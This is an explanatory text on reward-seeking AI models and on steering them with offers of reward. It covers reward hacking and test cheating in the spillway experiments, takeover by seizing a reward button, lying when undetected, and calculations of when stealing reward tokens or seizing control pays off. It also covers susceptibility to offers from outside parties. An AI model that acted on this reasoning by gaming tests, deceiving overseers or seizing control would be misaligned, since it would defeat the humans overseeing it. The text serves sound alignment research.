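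The discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* includes a dispute over the late o3 checkpoint. One participant thought that a model with a hidden long-term goal, or one that wanted to influence deployment, would not have taken bait as obvious as a stray grading note, because developers can easily train such behaviour away.

The participant who thought nobody could tell what the model wanted pointed out that it had not yet been trained to appear well behaved, so it had little reason to avoid seeking reward openly. It might also have started seeking reward to serve a longer-term goal, then come to do so out of habit because seeking reward directly worked so well in training. It would then rarely mention the original goal in its reasoning.

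The same participant thought honest tests would not settle the question, because the late checkpoint responded to almost any mention of reward with long speculation about what the testers wanted it to think.

Even so, this participant doubted that this model was pursuing a hidden plan, since it couldn't do long tasks. They worried that developers might take weak evidence of simple reward-seeking as reassurance about later models. The other participant still thought the grading note worked somewhat like an honest test, even if the model's reasoning was messy.

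The open misbehaviour makes it unlikely that the model is a careful, consistent schemer. It is much weaker evidence against a vaguer long-term aim that rarely affected the model's choices. The grader gap doesn't help rule out such an aim, because the model would follow the grader with or without it.

Belief training might help distinguish a model that wants high grades for their own sake from one that seeks them to protect or promote another goal, because it doesn't require the model to trust an offer in its prompt. Researchers could train the model on documents explaining that graders score a certain kind of task but that developers never use those scores for training or deployment decisions. On these tasks, the first model should still follow the grader, while the second would have no reason to. A model acting from habit might also keep following the grader, so the result would be more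 informative if the model stopped than if it continued.

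## Controlling agents through their rewards

What a model wants affects how its developers can steer it with reward. In training, the algorithm uses reward to change the policy, whatever the policy wants. Developers can also offer the model reward in exchange for something. An offer doesn't change the policy's parameters, so it works only on an agent that wants the reward and expects to get it.

Suppose our warehouse robot understands speech, and the manager wants it to stop for maintenance during a shift, which would mean three fewer deliveries. The manager could reward it whenever it happens to stop while a warning light is on. This training would make the robot more likely to stop, even if it values only parcels. But promising that same robot a +10 on the wire would not make it stop.

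Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) argues that an agent that wants reward may change its behaviour after very few training examples, because it only has to learn from them what now earns reward. If it trusts its developers, they may be able to simply tell it. But it will try to do well only in ways that someone might check, which is a serious problem in work such as safety research, where mistakes are hard to spot.

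Nobody yet knows whether reward-seeking models are harder to align overall. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) lists this question first. The strongest reason to expect trouble applies to models that seek reward as a means to something else.

### Offers that change nothing

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, gives a simple proof that some incentives cannot work. An agent chooses an action a to maximise its expected payoff

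E[u(a, ω) | I]

where ω is an uncertain outcome and I is the "incentive state", which covers the agent's pay, permissions and resources. If a new incentive leaves the agent's options and payoffs as they were, its best action stays the same, because it faces the same problem. Strictly, its beliefs about ω must stay the same too. For the robot that values parcels, a +10 on the wire has no place in u, so the promise cannot affect its choice.

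Su also ran an experiment with two language models and 60 office tasks, such as finding a free slot in several calendars. In half the runs, the prompt told the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. With a fixed small model, this message made no detectable difference. The model completed 54 tasks without it and 52 with it (p = 0.62).

In a second comparison, Su gave the more valuable tasks to a more expensive model with a larger thinking budget, and allowed one retry after any failure. All 60 tasks then succeeded under both the neutral prompt and the persuasive one, and both improvements were significant (p = 0.032 and p = 0.008, respectively). On the calendar tasks, which were the hardest, success under the neutral prompt rose from 60% to 100%. This cost 4.8 times as much, so the value delivered per unit of cost fell from 6.64 to 1.62.

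The first result is weak evidence that promises don't work, because only the 15 calendar tasks left much room for improvement. The second result doesn't show that the models responded to an incentive, because a stronger model with a second attempt should do better even without one.

Su's simulations show the effect of verification more clearly, though the simulated agents respond to pay because Su programmed them to. An unchecked bonus for claimed successes barely changed the value per unit of cost (7.12, compared with 7.09 without it), since an agent could collect the bonus just by claiming success. A full system of checked bonuses, earned permissions and task-by-task allocation raised the figure to 16.67, and false claims fell from 33% of claimed successes to 11.5%. Within that system, raising the bonus by half had no clear effect, but cutting the agent's permissions to a low level reduced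 the value per unit of cost by 75%.

### Who can make an offer

The table shows who could persuade the robot to stop for maintenance, depending on what it wants.

| What the robot wants | Who can make it an offer | When offers fail |
|---|---|---|
| The highest possible number on the screen | Anyone who can change the number | When the robot can use the keypad itself |
| At least 30 on the screen | Anyone who can change the number | Once the screen shows 30 |
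| The signal on the wire | Whoever controls the wire | When the robot can send the signal itself |
| Whatever its present reward program values | Anyone who can supply what the program values | When the payment depends on changing the program |
| Delivered parcels | Anyone who can get parcels delivered | When the payment is only reward |

An agent that pursues a high displayed score is easy to steer by changing the display. In MoneyWorld, the trained policy followed the displayed payoff when researchers rewrote the dashboard. An intruder with write access to such a display could also redirect the agent without changing its real reward.

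A robot that values outcomes according to its current reward program would refuse to switch to a program that gives higher rewards, because it would judge the switch by the current program. Its manager could still retrain it if the robot had no way to prevent this.

The manager could also bargain with the robot that values parcels. If the manager promised that a second robot would deliver five parcels during the maintenance stop, the first robot would gain two deliveries by agreeing to stop. If it valued parcels only because the manager wanted them delivered, the manager could just ask it to stop.

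### The reward button

In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes examines a very direct way to make offers to an AI. He imagines a future AI that plans with a learned value function, as he thinks the brain does. Its programmers connect its reward function to a button on a wall, then press the button a few times while the AI watches by video. Each press is easy to notice and comes just before the reward, so the AI should soon want more presses, much as a person can become addicted to a drug after a few doses. People can then offer it presses in exchange for work.

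The AI would not need millions of button presses to learn this, just as someone who has had one delicious meal at a restaurant can plan a complicated trip back. One reader doubted that the desire would last, since people with addictions often want to stop wanting the drug. Byrnes replied that this conflict comes from people's other drives, and that programmers should remove the AI's other drives before introducing the button.

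In his best case, the owner gives the AI $100,000 and promises to press the button if they can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. The owner then waits a year after the withdrawal before pressing it, so that lawyers and accountants can look for crimes or other tricks. The owner doesn't need to understand how the AI made the money.

This plan works only while earning a button press is easier for the AI than seizing the button or manipulating the person who presses it. Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable AI to seize the button, and probably to kill most or all humans so that nobody can interfere. He calls the plan terrible, but thinks people will be tempted to try it because it could be very profitable until it fails.

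Developers might use the reward button just long enough to get the AI to design a better alignment method. However, the AI would want to produce a plan that convinced them, whether or not it worked. Two copies of the AI could argue for and against the plan, but both would gain from taking over the buttons, so they might cooperate.

Better security could delay a takeover. Byrnes quotes a proposal from philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) to reward an AI with secret sequences of numbers that its designers generate in advance. The AI's goal is to obtain these sequences, so it can't produce the reward by tampering with its own machinery, and guards can destroy the sequences if the AI tries to steal them.

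Bostrom would also make each of these tokens worth 99% of the utility the AI could still gain. Suppose rebelling raises the risk of losing the next token from 1% to 2%. This lowers the AI's expected utility by 0.99% of its maximum, while all the later tokens together are worth only 1%. If the AI already expects to receive the token after next, it would lose more by rebelling than it could gain.

As Bostrom pointed out, though, the AI may not trust people to hand over the tokens. If it sees a 5% chance that they will change their minds or misjudge its work, and only a 3% chance that it would fail to steal the tokens, stealing is the better choice. Byrnes thinks tokens would be only marginally better than a button on a wall.

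### Hiding the reward

Developers could instead hide the button from the AI. In Byrnes's version, the AI sends an email, and people sometimes pause the AI while they read and score the email. The reward arrives as soon as the AI resumes. Because the AI never sees anyone press a button, it doesn't become attached to the button press. Sending a good email becomes satisfying in itself, as eating is when we are hungry.

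Developers who hide the button can also no longer offer the AI presses as an incentive, because an AI that doesn't want presses won't work to get them. They still control the AI's training. Hiding a score is also less useful if the agent can work out how someone will grade it. Hiding the dashboard was enough in MoneyWorld, but o3's late checkpoint acted on beliefs about graders that its prompts never mentioned.

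Byrnes still expects the AI with the hidden button to want to copy itself onto the internet and gain power. He explains part of his reasoning in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). He calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends only on an agent's visible actions or on the state of the world. Nearly all reward functions in the research literature are behaviourist, including game scores and models of human ratings.

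Punishing an AI for lying in practice means punishing it for getting caught lying. Suppose honesty earns 1, a lie that nobody notices earns 2, and a lie that someone notices earns −10. If people notice half of all lies, lying earns −4 on average, so a policy that cannot predict which lies people will notice earns more by being honest. But a policy that can predict this earns more by lying whenever nobody will notice. Better detection makes these opportunities rarer, though Byrnes thinks no detection will be perfect.

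Repeated punishment might not teach the AI to dislike breaking rules in general. Byrnes compares the AI to a prisoner whom guards have punished for several failed escapes, but who would still leave if the guards were gone and the front door were open. The AI could learn a rule with an exception, even if training favours simpler rules. Game-playing agents already learn, for example, that the ghosts in Pac-Man are dangerous except when they turn blue.

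Another objection is that companies have long trained language models on human ratings without producing models that plan coups. Byrnes replies that most of those models' abilities came from predicting text, so reinforcement learning influenced their behavior less. He is more worried about heavier training on tasks with automatic checks, since models trained that way have already lied and cheated.

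Byrnes's argument about lying is convincing for an agent that has got away with some lies and can recognise similar opportunities. It is less certain that such an agent would go on to seize power. Byrnes argues that a powerful copy outside the lab could help an AI with almost any goal, but he acknowledges that training often misses strategies that would earn more reward.

A reward function could instead depend on what happens inside the network. Byrnes thinks human social instincts work somewhat like this, responding to our thoughts as well as our actions. In *Reward Function Design*, he looks to these instincts for general principles, but he says he doesn't have all the answers.

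### Giving the agent what it wants

If a robot wants only to see at least 30 on the screen, the manager can type in 30 at the start of the shift. The robot then has no reason to fight for the keypad, but it also has no reason to deliver parcels unless it wants something else.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), by Alex Mallen, compares these preferences to hunger. Almost anyone would steal if they had no other way to eat, but people with enough food can pay attention to other things. Developers need almost no resources to satisfy a model that wants a high grade. If a model wants training to reinforce its behaviour, they can compute the update and never deploy the updated copy.

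Mallen proposes that developers offer the model real choices to find out how large the incentive must be. Let 1 be the value to the model of the best outcome that developers could provide using few resources, and 0 the value of what it gets if they catch it undermining them. Developers look for an incentive that the model values as much as a 99% chance of that best outcome, which makes the incentive worth 0.99. In deployment, they provide it unless they catch the model undermining them.

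If the model believes with probability c that they will pay, cooperating is worth 0.99c. Taking control to get the best outcome for itself is therefore worthwhile only if its chance of success is above

0.99 × c

With c = 0.8, the threshold is about 79%. A model that expects nothing from its developers would have reason to try even with a small chance of success.

The calculation fails if the model also has a more ambitious goal. Suppose easily satisfied desires make up 90% of its motivation and a desire for power makes up 10%. Once developers have satisfied the easy desires, those desires compete less with the desire for power, although the model would still lose what developers give it if they caught it. A model might also overestimate its chances, or be capable enough to succeed.

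Developers also may not be able to find out what rewards to offer. When Mallen tried a version of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. The denials may have been accurate, or the model may have hidden its preferences to avoid looking bad.

Satisfying a model's desire for reward may also make it less useful. If wanting reward is what keeps it working after its program has failed the tests ten times, a guaranteed reward could make it give up. Mallen suggests a small bonus for good work, and thinks a little extra training might restore the model's effort. But this training could also teach it to want more than developers can easily provide. The proposal seems best suited to a model that mostly wants to help and cheats only because it also wants a high score.

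### The spillway proposal

A model that cheats out of habit has no single desire that developers could satisfy. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026) proposes creating one. The title refers to the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam. Before reinforcement learning, developers would teach the model to want a good score on its current task. When faulty rewards later reinforced cheating, training would ideally strengthen this desire instead of something worse, such as a desire for power. In deployment, developers would tell the model that it will get the maximum score whatever it does, so that its other motives guide its behavior.

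The "score" in this proposal is what the scoring rule implies about the work, not a number stored anywhere, so the model would gain nothing by altering a record. Similarly, a student can be proud of an excellent essay even if the teacher records the wrong grade. Of the things our robot might value, the program's verdict is the closest to this score. Unlike an agent that keeps to its present reward function, the model must also accept a new scoring rule whenever developers announce one, so it has to believe what they say.

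The desire for a score might displace the desire to help. The model might also associate the skills it learns in training with getting a good score, and stop using them once its desire for a score is satisfied. And if some cheating becomes automatic, satisfying that desire will not stop it.

*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* (2026) reports the first tests. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents about PRISM-4, a fictional AI with a "score-drive" that its developers can satisfy. They then showed the model 200 examples in which PRISM-4 had an unsatisfied score-drive and decided to cheat on programming problems.

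The model then underwent reinforcement learning on 93 programming problems. Each problem had one wrong test, so a correct program could not earn the reward, but the model could see the tests and write the expected answers into its program. During training, the prompt said that the model's score-drive was unsatisfied. For the final test, on ten new problems, it said that the score-drive was satisfied.

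The researchers compared this with "inoculation prompting", which means asking the model to cheat in the training prompt so that it learns to cheat only when asked.

| Method | Cheating in the final test |
|---|---|
| Spillway documents and examples | About 10% |
| Spillway documents without the examples | About 100% |
| Best general request to cheat during training | About 50% |
| Request for the exact kind of cheating during training | About 0% |

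The comparison favours the spillway method, because the models with inoculation prompts had no preparation before reinforcement learning. The exact request worked best, but it requires developers to know in advance how the model will cheat, in which case they could probably detect and penalise the cheating. The spillway examples also benefited from advance knowledge, since they showed the same kind of cheating the model could use later.

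The model may have learned to cheat whenever the prompt contained "unsatisfied", without wanting a score. None of the 200 examples showed a satisfied model behaving honestly, but the documents described this behaviour, and the reasoning in at least one example mentioned it. The unsatisfied model also cheated on simple problems whose tests were all correct, where an honest program would have earned the full score, which looks more like a learned response to the prompt than a desire for a score. Telling the unsatisfied model that only honest solutions will score would help settle the question.

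The tests also provide little evidence about whether a satisfied model stays useful. Every training problem rewarded cheating, so the model learned nothing worth keeping, and the researchers note that not training it would have been best.

### Offers from other people

A model that responds to its developers' offers may respond to other people's offers too. *secret loyalties likely raise remote influenceability* uses the term "remote-influenceability" for a model's responsiveness to a distant party that can credibly advance its reward. Such a model could behave like a schemer without having a long-term goal of its own. In February 2026, Mallen wrote a post on whether reward-seekers would respond to distant incentives.

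Redwood Research describes how another AI, or a person trying to take power, could get a model's help by promising it reward. They might not even have to contact the model, because whoever controls it in future could reward it for what it did earlier, using almost no resources. A model that expected this might side with whoever it thought would win.

Such offers would be especially tempting to a model with no limit on how much reward it wants. Suppose its developers offer a reward of 1, and it sees a 1 in 500 chance that someone else will later give it 1,000. The second offer is worth 2 on average. But if the model does not care about reward above 1, the second offer is worth only 0.002. If developers reliably give such a model close to the most it wants, it is very hard for anyone else to make a better offer. This is one reason Redwood Research gives for satisfying a model's preferences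 when doing so takes few resources.

Training might remove a model's interest in rewards outside its current episode. Redwood Research (2026) argues in another post that a model with this interest would sometimes give up reward within the episode, which training would discourage. The argument works for conflicts that arise in training. If the interest never reduces the model's reward there, training would not discourage it. The model might also have no current reward to give up in deployment, where developers often do no further training.

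Developers could try to create the missing conflicts. One proposal is to train several copies of a model in situations that look identical, have a different person design each copy's reward function, and deploy only the copy that developers rewarded. That copy would have received no reward for guessing what the other people wanted, so it might learn to ignore them. It is harder to predict whether it would also ignore someone who offered far more reward than anyone had in training.
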